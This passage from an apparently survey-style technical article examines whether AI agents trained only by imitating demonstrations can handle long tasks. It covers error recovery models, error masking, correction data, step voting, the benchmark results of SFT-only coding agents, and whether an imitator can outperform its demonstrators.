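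On the command-line tasks, adding demonstrations helped the student less than having the teacher continue from states the student had reached. An 8B student trained on 1,520 demonstrations scored 11.4%, and one trained on ten times as many scored 13.2%. Plain cloning had also plateaued in Ross and colleagues' kart-racing and Mario experiments. A mixture of 760 demonstrations and 760 three-turn continuations reached 19.1%, and the teacher cost 83% less than it did for the best result from demonstrations alone. Single-turn continuations brought no improvement (11.3%), perhaps because recovering from a mistake in a terminal usually takes several commands.

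Zhao and colleagues varied the length of the text used in training, and their results fit the theory better. Using the student's own text raised accuracy by 3.55 points when training covered 4,096 tokens of each answer. Given the overall average gain of 1.8 points, this implies almost no gain when training covered only 128 tokens. This is expected if the mismatch builds up as the student writes, because the student's and teacher's texts have had little chance to diverge after 128 tokens. But both cases were tested on the same math problems, where nothing outside the text changes in response to the student's mistakes.

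Lauffer and colleagues found a weak trend in the same direction. They grouped their takeover runs by when Claude took over and trained a separate 32B model on each group, mixed with an equal number of demonstrations. The models scored 31.0% for takeovers in the first few turns, 32.4% for those from turn 7 to 15 and 32.6% for later ones. The difference between the lowest and highest scores is eight tasks out of 500.

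If covariate shift compounds, the gap between the two kinds of student should widen as the number of steps grows. A direct test would give both the same type of task in several lengths, with steps of equal difficulty, as in the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues. None of these teams ran such a test. Nearly all of their students had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the one much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, had no SFT version to compare it with. The measured gaps of four to seven points apply to small and medium-sized models on bug-fixing tasks of up to about 100 turns. They give little basis for predicting the gap for a much stronger model on a task of several thousand turns.

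## Ways to learn recovery from demonstrations alone

An agent that works for thousands of turns will make mistakes, so whether it finishes depends partly on how often it recovers. Miranda's alternative to LeCun's formula is a chain with two states. An agent that is on track leaves the track with probability ε at each step, and an agent that is off track returns with probability r. If $p_t$ is the chance of being on track after t steps, then

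$$p_{t+1}=(1-\epsilon)\,p_t+r\,(1-p_t)$$

and an agent that starts on track has

$$p_t=\frac{r}{\epsilon+r}+\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+r}\,(1-\epsilon-r)^t$$

With ε = 0.01 and r = 0, this is LeCun's curve, and the chance of staying on track for 1,000 steps is about 0.004%. With r = 0.2, the second term almost vanishes within 20 steps, after which the agent is off track about 4.8% of the time, however long the task. Over 1,000 steps, it spends about 47 steps off track, compared with about 900 without recovery.

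The long-run share of time off track depends only on the ratio of ε to r, so doubling r helps as much as halving ε. Each slip keeps the agent off track for 1/r steps on average, or five in this example. This 1/r is similar to the recoverability u in the earlier bounds, except that here the agent has to repair the mistake itself.

If some mistakes are irreversible, the chance of success again falls exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose that one slip in 100 can't be undone. The agent has about a 91% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without such a slip, but only a 39% chance of getting through 10,000. Raising r doesn't help, so the developer has to prevent these mistakes or make them reversible, for example by keeping backups. For all other mistakes, the question is whether an agent can learn a high r by imitation.

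### How well agents recover from real mistakes

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents that operate a desktop computer recover from mistakes. They collected 619 failed runs by six agents and located the mistake that caused each failure. They then restored the computer to its state between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake and had an agent continue from there. They presented the earlier history to the agent as its own and did not warn it that anything was wrong.

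No agent noticed more than 44% of the errors at any of the six starting points, and even with three tries per task, none completed more than 25.5% of the tasks. Being good at the tasks didn't guarantee recovery. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of the tasks in a related benchmark when it started from scratch, but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs.

These figures probably understate r for ordinary slips, because the test includes only mistakes that an agent had already failed to repair, but they show that a constant r is too simple. Of the errors that Hu and colleagues annotated, 78% became visible three or more steps after the mistake, and the median delay was 17 steps. An agent that reads records from the wrong year or adds an event to the wrong calendar gets no error message. The agents also saw only their 20 most recent screenshots, so evidence of a mistake could drop out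 of view before the problem became obvious. If every slip stayed hidden for 17 steps and then took five to repair, an agent with ε = 0.01 would be off track 18% of the time.

### Repairs that the demonstrations already contain

Imitation can teach recovery only if the data include it. Some web text includes recovery, as do a teacher's recorded runs. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained bug-fixing agents on runs by a much larger Qwen model. They found that even the larger model's successful runs often contained invalid commands and failed attempts that it later corrected.

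Such repairs vary in quality. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, scored 155,144 successful runs by how well organized they were. Two of the runs fixed the same bug, one in 36 steps and the other in 73, with many interrupted commands. Part of the score measures what the agent did after an error. An agent gets a 0 for repeating the same kind of action on the same files and a 1 for changing both the kind of action and the files. The shorter run got a 1 on this part and the longer one a 0.

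Students trained on the 1,024 highest-scoring runs fixed more bugs than students trained on random runs or on the lowest-scoring ones. Behavior after errors accounts for only a tenth of the score, so this is better evidence for training on tidy demonstrations in general than for training on good repairs. Choosing the tidiest runs could even remove useful examples of recovery, since a run without mistakes contains none.

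### Error masking

A student that copies a teacher exactly acquires the teacher's ε as well as its r. Error masking is an attempt to learn the repairs without the mistakes. The wrong steps stay in the history that the student reads, but the training loss skips them:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t m_t\,\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for a wrong step and 1 otherwise. If the teacher opens a file with an invalid line number, reads the error message and tries again, the student trains only on the second attempt. With enough data, it learns how the teacher acts in a given situation when the teacher doesn't make a mistake.

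Tao and colleagues found the wrong steps by searching the computer's replies for error messages. They did not count failed tests or attempts to reproduce the bug, because running a test that fails is often the right step. Training without masking lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified by 2.0 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter student and 2.2 points for a 32-billion-parameter one, or about ten of the 500 tasks.

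An outside test found a smaller benefit. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-billion-parameter student three times with a version of this masking and three times without. Masking raised the average score from 63.3% to 64.6% on a multilingual set of bug-fixing tasks and from 41.2% to 41.6% on SWE-bench Pro. The scores with masking varied so much between the three trainings that both gains could be chance. This version may also have been too weak to have much effect, since it masked errors only in successful runs, and only 292 of the 1,500 runs in the training data had succeeded.

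Other teams have used masking outside bug fixing. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) applies it to agents for remote-sensing tasks, and *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) masks a wrong first answer while training on the critique and revision that follow.

A search for error messages misses mistakes that don't produce one. Hu and colleagues traced 57% of failures to errors in planning or perception, and a filter based on such a search would leave many of these in the training loss.

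### When corrections don't transfer

Developers can also write or generate corrections specifically for training. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tested this on competition-style math problems in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A Gemini model answered each problem, then gave a second answer that had to correct any mistake in the first, without being told whether there was one. They fine-tuned the model on wrong first answers paired with right second ones, and separately on its own successful revisions.

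| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| The same, plus right answers left unchanged | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Own successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |

The fourth column is close to r, and fine-tuning barely changed it. The paired examples mainly taught the model to leave correct answers unchanged. When Kumar and colleagues added examples in which both answers were correct, the model no longer corrected any wrong answers or made any correct ones wrong.

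They also found that during training, the model got better at fixing a set of wrong answers collected beforehand, including answers to problems it hadn't trained on. But it got worse at fixing the new answers it was producing. Fine-tuning had changed the model's mistakes, so the corrections no longer matched them. This is covariate shift again, even though the original mistakes came from the same model.

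Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the model's current attempts, with a reward for correct answers and a bonus for improving on the first one. Before training, the model's second answer was on average 11 points less accurate than its first. After training, it was about 4 points more accurate. They concluded that reinforcement learning is essential for a model that learns self-correction from its own data. Their experiment didn't cover corrections by a stronger teacher, and the model had no test results or error messages to help it.

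### Corrections that start from an agent's failures

Since then, several teams have built correction data around mistakes that agents really make. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) uses invented mistakes instead. It inserts a wrong tool call and its correction into an expert's run without changing the correct next action. Invented mistakes are easy to produce, but they may not be the kind agents make. Hu and colleagues found that 71% of the errors in an older dataset with injected mistakes were errors of execution, such as a misplaced click. In the failures of the six agents, most errors were bad decisions.

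*Reflective Recovery* (2026) uses a model's own wrong beginnings in reasoning problems. The model reads the beginning as context and trains only on a new continuation that recovers from it. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar method for a 314-billion-parameter model that includes agent tasks:

1. Fine-tune a preliminary model on demonstrations.
2. Have it attempt agent tasks and look for the decisions that lead to failure.
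3. Create related situations and obtain a corrected action or continuation for each, given the same history.
4. Add the corrections to the other training data and discard the preliminary model.
5. Fine-tune a new model from the original pretrained one.

This resembles a single round of DAgger. The corrections cover situations that a cloned agent reaches, but the new model will make somewhat different mistakes from the preliminary one. We can't tell from Motif 3's final scores how much the corrections helped, because the finished model also learned from six teachers trained by reinforcement learning.

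In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected failed command-line runs by a 9-billion-parameter model and saved the state of the computer at the end of each one. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then continued from the saved state. It was told that the attempt had failed but not which tests had failed. Xie and colleagues kept about 10,000 successful recoveries and fine-tuned the small model on 6,000 of them, computing the loss only on the stronger model's part. They then added reinforcement learning, because the small model's failures would change as it learned. After both stages, its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 20.2% to 34.8%. This gain combines both stages, so it doesn't show how much the demonstrations contributed. The training prompt also told the small model to recover from a failed attempt, so the model got little practice at noticing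 a problem unprompted.

Hu and colleagues removed such hints before training. To create the training data, they had a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model continue from failed runs, giving it increasingly specific hints about the earlier error until a program confirmed that it had completed the task. If it never succeeded, a stronger model took over. They then fine-tuned the Qwen model on 8,577 of these recoveries, without the hints. On new tasks, the share of errors it noticed rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. When it started tasks from the beginning, it completed 24.5% of those in the related benchmark in at least one of three tries, up from 9.2%.

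This is the strongest evidence so far that supervised training can raise r, but it doesn't fully answer Kumar and colleagues. The test errors came from the same six agents that supplied the training errors, not from the newly trained model. The gain from a fresh start involves the new model's own mistakes, but it may also reflect better basic skills, since every training example ends with a completed task.

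Having an expert take over during the student's own runs addresses the same mismatch. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes repeating these takeovers as the student improves, so that the data reflect its current errors.

### Error messages and test results

The model in Kumar and colleagues' experiment had to judge its answers unaided, whereas a coding agent can run its program. A failed test shows that something is wrong, and the output often includes a clue to the cause. The agent reads this output as ordinary text, so it can use the feedback while working even if it was trained without rewards.

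The agent still has to seek out this feedback, and demonstrations can teach it to do so. A bug-fixing agent usually begins by reproducing the bug, which gives it a check to run again after its change. In Tao and colleagues' work, 39% of the student's failures early in training involved not reproducing the bug. After one pass through the demonstrations, these failures had disappeared. Running out of turns then became a common problem, and later the student usually failed by changing the wrong part of the code or making the wrong change in the right part.

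Tao and colleagues found that success rose as they allowed the agent more turns, and so more feedback, but leveled off at around 100 to 140 turns. By then the agent had either solved the problem or met an obstacle that further attempts didn't overcome.

An agent's own checks can also miss the mistake. In the ordinary runs that *SWE-Trail* collected for training, 87% of those with a code change included a check after the last edit, yet only 19% of all runs fixed the bug, so many agents must have submitted a wrong fix after checking it. Feedback is more reliable when a program can judge every step, as the checker for the proof language Lean does, but few agent tasks have such a program.

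### Splitting a task into steps and voting

Another approach prevents mistakes by checking each step before the agent acts on it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models asked to write out the whole solution failed beyond five or six disks, which need at most 63 moves.

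The system, called MAKER, handles each move separately:

1. A new call to the model receives the general strategy, the last move and the current position of the disks, but no other history.
2. The model gives the next move and the position that results.
3. The software discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, since these are more often wrong.
4. It keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other, then makes that move and goes on to the next.

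GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, completed the puzzle this way without a single error.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance that the right answer wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

With p = 0.999 and a single answer per move, the model would have essentially no chance of solving the puzzle. Requiring the chosen answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The input to each call also never contains earlier mistakes in the reasoning, which removes one cause of self-conditioning.

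Voting needs small steps, because if each call had to produce 10,000 moves, two correct answers would rarely come up in the same vote, and the puzzle would cost more than 10,000 times as much by Meyerson and colleagues' formula. Voting also lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, requiring a three-vote lead reduces its accuracy to 23%.

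Errors must also be largely independent. On 10,000 randomly chosen steps, two runs of GPT-4.1-mini never failed on the same step. But in the full puzzle, some steps were unusually error-prone, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method because the strategy is known in advance, a short description captures the whole state, and each position has one right move under that strategy. In bug fixing, by contrast, someone has to discover the steps, the relevant state may be spread over many files, and two good edits can look completely different. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a version that divides tasks by itself. MAKER shows that very long tasks are possible despite a small error rate per call, but it gives little indication of how well an agent would do on a long task that nobody has divided up for it.

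When steps are hard to compare, developers can choose among whole attempts. Tao and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of 16 fixes was right, and this raised the 32-billion-parameter student's success rate by 6.2 points. The second model learned from runs labeled as successes or failures, so the improvement depended on outcome data.

### Which remedies are still imitation

The remedies differ in where the mistakes come from and in what decides which examples to use, which affects whether the agent still counts as imitation-only:

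| Remedy | Source of the mistakes | Extra signal | Is the agent still imitation-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs in web text or teacher runs | People or the teacher | None, or a filter for success | Yes |
| Error masking (Tao and colleagues) | The teacher | Error messages | Yes |
| Corrections of a discarded model's failures (Motif Technologies) | A preliminary model | Which runs failed | Yes, at the fine-tuning stage |
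| Teacher recoveries (Xie and colleagues, first stage) | The student before training | Task tests | Unclear |
| Recoveries found with hints (Hu and colleagues) | Six agents | Task tests | Unclear |
| Reinforcement learning (Kumar and colleagues; Xie and colleagues, second stage) | The agent itself | Reward | No |
| Feedback during a task | The agent itself | Error messages and tests, read as text | Yes |
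| Voting on steps (Meyerson and colleagues) | The agent itself | Agreement between answers | Yes |

The table considers each method by itself and ignores any reinforcement learning in the starting model's own training.

Both unclear cases use supervised learning, but which continuations the student copies depends on the outcome of the task. In the first stage of *ReTerm*, a teacher wrote those continuations, so the filter resembles the usual practice of discarding failed demonstrations. Hu and colleagues' model generated most of its continuations itself if its hinted attempts usually succeeded, and training a model on its own successes is a crude form of reinforcement learning. A rule that allowed imitation would need to specify whether a single round of such training counts as imitation.

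Motif Technologies' method of restarting from the pretrained model would be harder to exclude under such a rule, because the final model can learn from failures without training on its own attempts. Another model made the mistakes, and the final model trains on the corrections as ordinary demonstrations.

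## How well imitation-only agents perform

Agents whose final training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on recorded runs now solve between half and three-quarters of the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On the much longer task of rebuilding a whole program from scratch, the best of them pass about half of the tests on average, or 56% with software that divides the work into stages. These scores are weaker evidence about imitation than they appear, because most of the agents started from models that had probably been trained with reinforcement learning, and they imitated other AI models.

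### Agents that fix bugs

Five projects trained agents with about 30 billion parameters to fix bugs. They used much the same loss but collected very different data.

In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) aimed for a method that a small team could afford. They prompted a teacher model, GLM-4.6, to fix an unspecified problem near a randomly chosen function. The teacher then wrote a description of its change and tried to reproduce the change from that description alone. This requires no tests, so any codebase can supply training data. The resulting agent, SERA-32B, scored 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified with a context window of 32,000 tokens and 54.2% with one of 64,000. Shen and colleagues estimated that beating earlier fully open agents costs about $2,000, including data and training.

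Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger one, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The larger model made 258,134 attempts at about 51,000 tasks, and the smaller one trained only on the 155,144 that passed the tests. Generating the data cost about $130,000, and the smaller model reached 59.4%.

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, used the same teacher in two stages. The student first learned from 300,000 runs in which the teacher could read and edit code but not execute it, which avoids setting up a working environment for every project. It then learned from 13,000 ordinary runs. The final agent, SWE-Hero-32B, scored 62.2%, compared with 55.7% without the first stage. On a multilingual benchmark, it scored 44.1%, compared with 30.8% without the first stage.

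*Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) collected 207,489 runs in nine programming languages from two teachers, and its best student scored 61.7%. Tao and colleagues trained their SWE-Lego agents on 18,000 validated runs, using the error masking described earlier. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 52.6% and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 42.2%.

### Agents that build whole programs

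Newer projects trained agents on longer tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The score is the average share of hidden tests that the new program passes. In *MindForge*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on only 973 runs by GLM-5.2, with an average of about 180 turns per run. Qwen's score rose from 37.98% to 49.51%, and it improved on 152 of the 200 programs.

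The student also improved on seven benchmarks it hadn't trained for. It went from 68.8% to 73.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 47% to 78% on translating whole projects into Rust. It rose from 1.8% to 15.9% on a set of 113 long engineering tasks.

In *ProgramGym*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) did similar work with a different student and teacher. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes RepoHorizen, an agent that learned to write complete software projects from written descriptions. RepoHorizen's score on NL2Repo-Bench, which tests this skill, nearly doubled.

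| Trained by | Starting model | Teacher | Training runs | Benchmark | Before | After | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | GLM-4.6 | 25,224 | SWE-bench Verified | 24.4% | 49.5% | 60.8% |
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | A larger Qwen model | 18,000 | SWE-bench Verified | 24.4% | 52.6% | – |
| Together AI | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 155,144 | SWE-bench Verified | 24.4% | 59.4% | 69.6% |
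| Ahmad and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B | 207,489 | SWE-bench Verified | 51.6% | 61.7% | 80.2% and 72.0% |
| Ludwig and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 313,000 | SWE-bench Verified | – | 62.2% | 69.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | GLM-5.2 | 973 | ProgramBench | 38.0% | 49.5% | 64.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Runs on up to 1,648 programs | ProgramBench | 34.9% | 42.8% | 57.7% |
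| *From Repositories to Training Environments* | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.8-Max | 10,947 | NL2Repo-Bench | 23.8% | 46.4% | 55.9% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the teams used different tools and input length limits. Shen and colleagues report the 24.4% for Qwen3-32B with a 32,000-token limit, and Ludwig and colleagues report the 69.6% for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Together AI reports a gain of 23.0% for its own model, but the gain was about 35 points if the starting score was near 24%.

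### Compared with reinforcement learning and frontier models

At 32 billion parameters, agents trained by SFT alone match or beat published agents that used reinforcement learning. The best SFT-only agents score about 62% on SWE-bench Verified. Ludwig and colleagues list two agents trained on software tasks by reinforcement learning alone, which scored 36.6% and 42.2%, and Shen and colleagues list another at 39.4%. Three agents that combined SFT with reinforcement learning scored 54.6%, 58.0% and 61.4%.

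The SFT students copied models many times their size, which had probably acquired some of their skill through reinforcement learning, so the students' results don't show that imitation is the better way to learn. Shen and colleagues calculate that their method costs 26 times less than reinforcement learning for the same performance, but their figure leaves out the cost of training GLM-4.6.

Adding reinforcement learning to an SFT agent makes for a fairer test. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports scores for one model at each stage:

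| Tasks | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 31.9% | 35.2% | 43.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2.3% | 15.7% | 20.2% |

Reinforcement learning provided most of the gain on the first set and SFT most of it on the second. A starting score of 2.3% suggests that the model could barely operate in that setting, and demonstrations seem to fix this kind of problem quickly. On the first set, training with a simpler reward for correct fixes alone reached 39.6%, so a little over half of the gain from reinforcement learning came from rewarding success.

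Frontier models score much higher on SWE-bench. *From Repositories to Training Environments* lists Claude Opus 5 at 96.0% and GPT-5.6-sol at 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and newer models have since replaced both. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 scores 79.2%, compared with 51.3% for the MindForge student. On building whole projects, RepoHorizen scores 46.4%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 45.1% but well below Claude Opus 5's 75.3%.

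Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to the lack of reinforcement learning, because frontier models are probably also much larger. RepoHorizen uses 3 billion parameters for each token, while its teacher uses 95 billion. None of these teams trained a student close to the size of a frontier model.

### Whether longer tasks widen the gap

If a student's errors compounded strongly, its score should be a smaller fraction of its teacher's on longer tasks. RepoHorizen's score is about the same fraction of its teacher's whether it has to fix one bug (84% on SWE-bench Verified) or write a whole project (83% on NL2Repo-Bench).

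The imitation-trained model does much worse on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of varied command-line tasks, where it scores 40.5% against the teacher's 86.6%, most likely because its demonstrations consisted entirely of building software projects. The same team also trained six copies of the starting model, each on a different existing bug-fixing dataset of about 11,000 runs by the same teacher. They scored between 22.6% and 25.2% on NL2Repo-Bench, compared with 23.8% for the starting model, so they learned almost nothing about building a project from the bug-fixing demonstrations. Five of the six even became worse at SWE-bench Verified. The content of the demonstrations seems to matter more here than the length of the task.

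The MindForge runs are the longest for which an SFT agent's behavior is known in any detail. On ProgramBench, the student made an average of 373 tool calls per program, twice as many as before training and twice as many as the teacher made in the demonstrations. The share of its commands that failed fell from 11.0% to 9.4%, but because it issued more commands, the number of failures per program rose from about 19 to about 35. It still scored higher, so most of these errors must have been recoverable. After training, the student followed a recovery step with an edit to its program 49% of the time, up from 32%, compared with 64% for the teacher.

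ProgramBench gives credit for every test passed, so one mistake rarely reduces the score to zero. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, SFT raised the average score from 34.9% to 42.8%, but the number of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests fell from seven to three out of 200. With counts this small, the drop could be due to chance. Their teacher model reached the 95% threshold on only nine programs, so finishing a program completely is also hard for models trained with far more resources.

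Yang and colleagues gained much more by changing the agent's scaffold, the software that manages its work. Their scaffold starts each stage in a fresh session, passes on written notes instead of the full history, and returns to the last version that compiled if a round fails. This raised the untrained model's score from 34.9% to 55.7%. The SFT model scored 56.3% with the same scaffold, so the demonstrations added only 0.6 points. Much of the trouble on these long tasks apparently came from lost information and damaged code, which the scaffold can fix without training.

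Other results suggest that length does cause some trouble. SERA-32B and Devstral-Small-2, a model with 24 billion parameters, score about the same when they can read up to 32,000 tokens (49.5% and 50.0%). At 64,000 tokens, Devstral-Small-2 leads 59.1% to 54.2%. Shen and colleagues point out that they never trained SERA-32B on sequences longer than 32,000 tokens and did no reinforcement learning on it, and either could explain the difference.

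Ludwig and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. SWE-Hero-32B was 1.7 points behind its teacher on SWE-bench Verified when neither model could execute code, and 7.4 points behind when both could and runs were longer. On the multilingual benchmark, the gap grew from 2.1 to 10.6 points. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but SWE-Hero-32B had also seen over 20 times as many demonstrations without execution as with it.

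A drop in success as the number of turns rises is weak evidence that imitation causes errors to compound. Ludwig and colleagues sorted the SWE-bench Verified tasks by how many turns SWE-Hero-32B took, and found that it succeeded less often on tasks that took more turns. But agents also take more turns when a task is hard or when they are stuck. In Together AI's data, the teacher's failed runs were 18% to 28% longer than its successful ones. RepoHorizen's teacher completed 23.0% of its attempts perfectly on the smallest fifth of projects and 13.4% on the largest fifth. Researchers would have to show that students' success falls faster than their teachers' does before attributing the decline to imitation.

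SFT agents also have some trouble with unfamiliar situations and loops. Ahmad and colleagues' student models scored 0.7 to 4.6 points lower when tested in a different scaffold from the one they were trained on. In one scaffold, the researchers' main agent got stuck in a loop in 5% to 10% of cases and used up all its turns.

### How pure each case is

Most of the agents above don't meet the strict definition of an imitation-only agent, because their starting models had probably been through reinforcement learning.

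| Trained by | Reinforcement learning in the starting model? | Which runs the team kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Yes | Runs without any test of correctness |
| Tao and colleagues | Yes, for the 32B version | Validated runs |
| Together AI | Yes, for the 32B version | Runs that passed all tests |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Very likely | Complete runs, including failed fixes |
| Ludwig and colleagues | Probably not on agent tasks | Complete runs, including failed fixes |
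| Chen and colleagues | Very likely | Runs whose final program compiled |
| Yang and colleagues | Very likely | Runs with a high enough test score |
| *From Repositories to Training Environments* | Very likely | Runs with a reward above 0.5 |

The starting model matters most in the newest projects. Qwen3.6-27B already solved 68.8% of SWE-bench Verified before Chen and colleagues trained it on demonstrations, and 73.8% afterward, so most of the final score came from the starting model. Demonstrations helped far more when Ahmad and colleagues trained an older, general-purpose Qwen3 model, whose score rose from 22.0% to 56.0%.

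The smaller Qwen3 models are an intermediate case because they learned to reason from a teacher's answers and scores, without rewards for being correct. The SWE-Lego agent with 8 billion parameters (42.2%) and Together AI's agent with 4 billion (43.0%) both started from these models. Whether these agents count as imitation-only depends on whether scoring by a teacher counts as reinforcement learning.

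The teachers in the table are all AI models, and probably all were trained with reinforcement learning, so even a student that meets the definition may be copying strategies its teacher learned from reward.

Filtering runs by success lets reward influence training too, but the filter seems to matter little. Shen and colleagues compared training on sets of runs that differed in how much of the original code change the teacher had reproduced. With up to 7,400 runs, they found no significant difference between training on complete matches and training on runs that reproduced nothing. They suggest that a failed run can still teach an agent how to search a codebase and turn an intention into an edit. However, they measured success by overlap with the original change, which may itself have been wrong.

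Ahmad and colleagues did use tests, and their students scored 2 to 3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 7 to 8 points higher on the multilingual benchmark when the data included failed fixes. Keeping the failures also more than doubled the amount of data, which may be the real reason for the gain. The strong student that He and colleagues trained on unfiltered runs got worse, so failed runs may do more harm to a model that is already competent. For weaker students, at least, scores don't seem to depend on keeping only successful runs.

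### The cleanest cases

The best evidence that an agent can do well without any reinforcement learning of its own comes from two projects that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a pretrained model without instruction tuning. Ahmad and colleagues report scores on SWE-bench Verified of 62.4% for OpenSWE-32B and 56.1% for daVinci-Dev-32B. Ludwig and colleagues classify both as SFT agents. If that is accurate, both count as imitation-only, and OpenSWE-32B has the highest score of any SFT agent of its size in their comparison. To get enough training data, OpenSWE's team built 45,000 working environments from 12,800 software projects.

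SWE-Hero-32B is nearly as clean an example of an imitation-only agent. It started from a 2024 instruction-tuned coding model, released before reinforcement learning on agent tasks was common, though the model's instruction tuning may have included some training on rewards or preferences. SWE-Hero-32B scores almost the same as OpenSWE-32B, so an agent of this size can probably reach about 60% on SWE-bench Verified without reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

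The older starting model even did better in one comparison. Shen and colleagues report that, after training on the same collection of runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a Qwen2.5 model scored 32.6% and Qwen3-32B scored 25.6%. They think the data had been tuned to suit Qwen2.5, so the result doesn't show that earlier reinforcement learning does harm.

These older models scored much lower with small amounts of SFT. R2E-Gym-32B, which also started from a Qwen2.5 coding model, reached 34.4% after learning from 3,231 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference from SWE-Hero-32B's 62.2% reflects both a better teacher and about 100 times as many runs. Ludwig and colleagues varied the amount of data separately, using the first stage of their method and a 14-billion-parameter student. Going from 4,000 to 150,000 tasks raised the student's score from 42.1% to 49.1%, and most of the improvement came early.

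There is even less evidence about human demonstrators. Together AI compares its dataset of coding runs with five other open datasets, and AI models produced all six. Public code archives contain millions of finished changes by people, but rarely the commands, mistakes and test results that led to them. The oldest models that METR measured had learned only from human text, without demonstrations of agent work. Neither those models nor OpenSWE-32B learned to act only from recordings of people, and there is no good measurement of a modern pretrained model that did. Cohen and Hutter's safety argument is about this kind of agent.

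## Whether an imitator can surpass its demonstrators

An agent trained only on recordings of people can fall short because it drifts into situations the recordings don't cover, or because the people weren't very good at the task. Corrections, backups and better scaffolds limit the damage from drift, but they don't make the demonstrators more skilled.

The theory of imitation bounds only the gap between the imitator and its demonstrator. An agent that perfectly imitates a programmer who fixes 40% of bugs will also fix 40% of bugs. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the field's usual aim as replicating the expert's behavior. However, some models trained only to predict what people do have outperformed everyone they learned from.

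### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose k demonstrators contribute equally to the data in every situation, and a model learns the data perfectly. Its probability of taking action a in situation s is then the average of theirs:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

If a model picks actions with the average of its demonstrators' probabilities, its expected reward is the average of their rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to prove that such a model never beats its best demonstrator, even with unlimited data.

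The result changes if the model favors its most likely actions. Developers control this with a setting called the temperature, τ, which turns each probability p(a) into

$$p_\tau(a)=\frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1 nothing changes, and near 0 the model always takes its most likely action, which amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators. Say they choose the right action 40% of the time. The other 60% could be spread evenly over six different mistakes, or everyone could make the same mistake:

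| Temperature | Right action, six different mistakes | Right action, one shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games between players below a certain rating. The training text contained each game's moves and final result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

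At a temperature near zero, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. A lead of 450 points corresponds to an expected score of over 90% against the weaker player. But the model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players.

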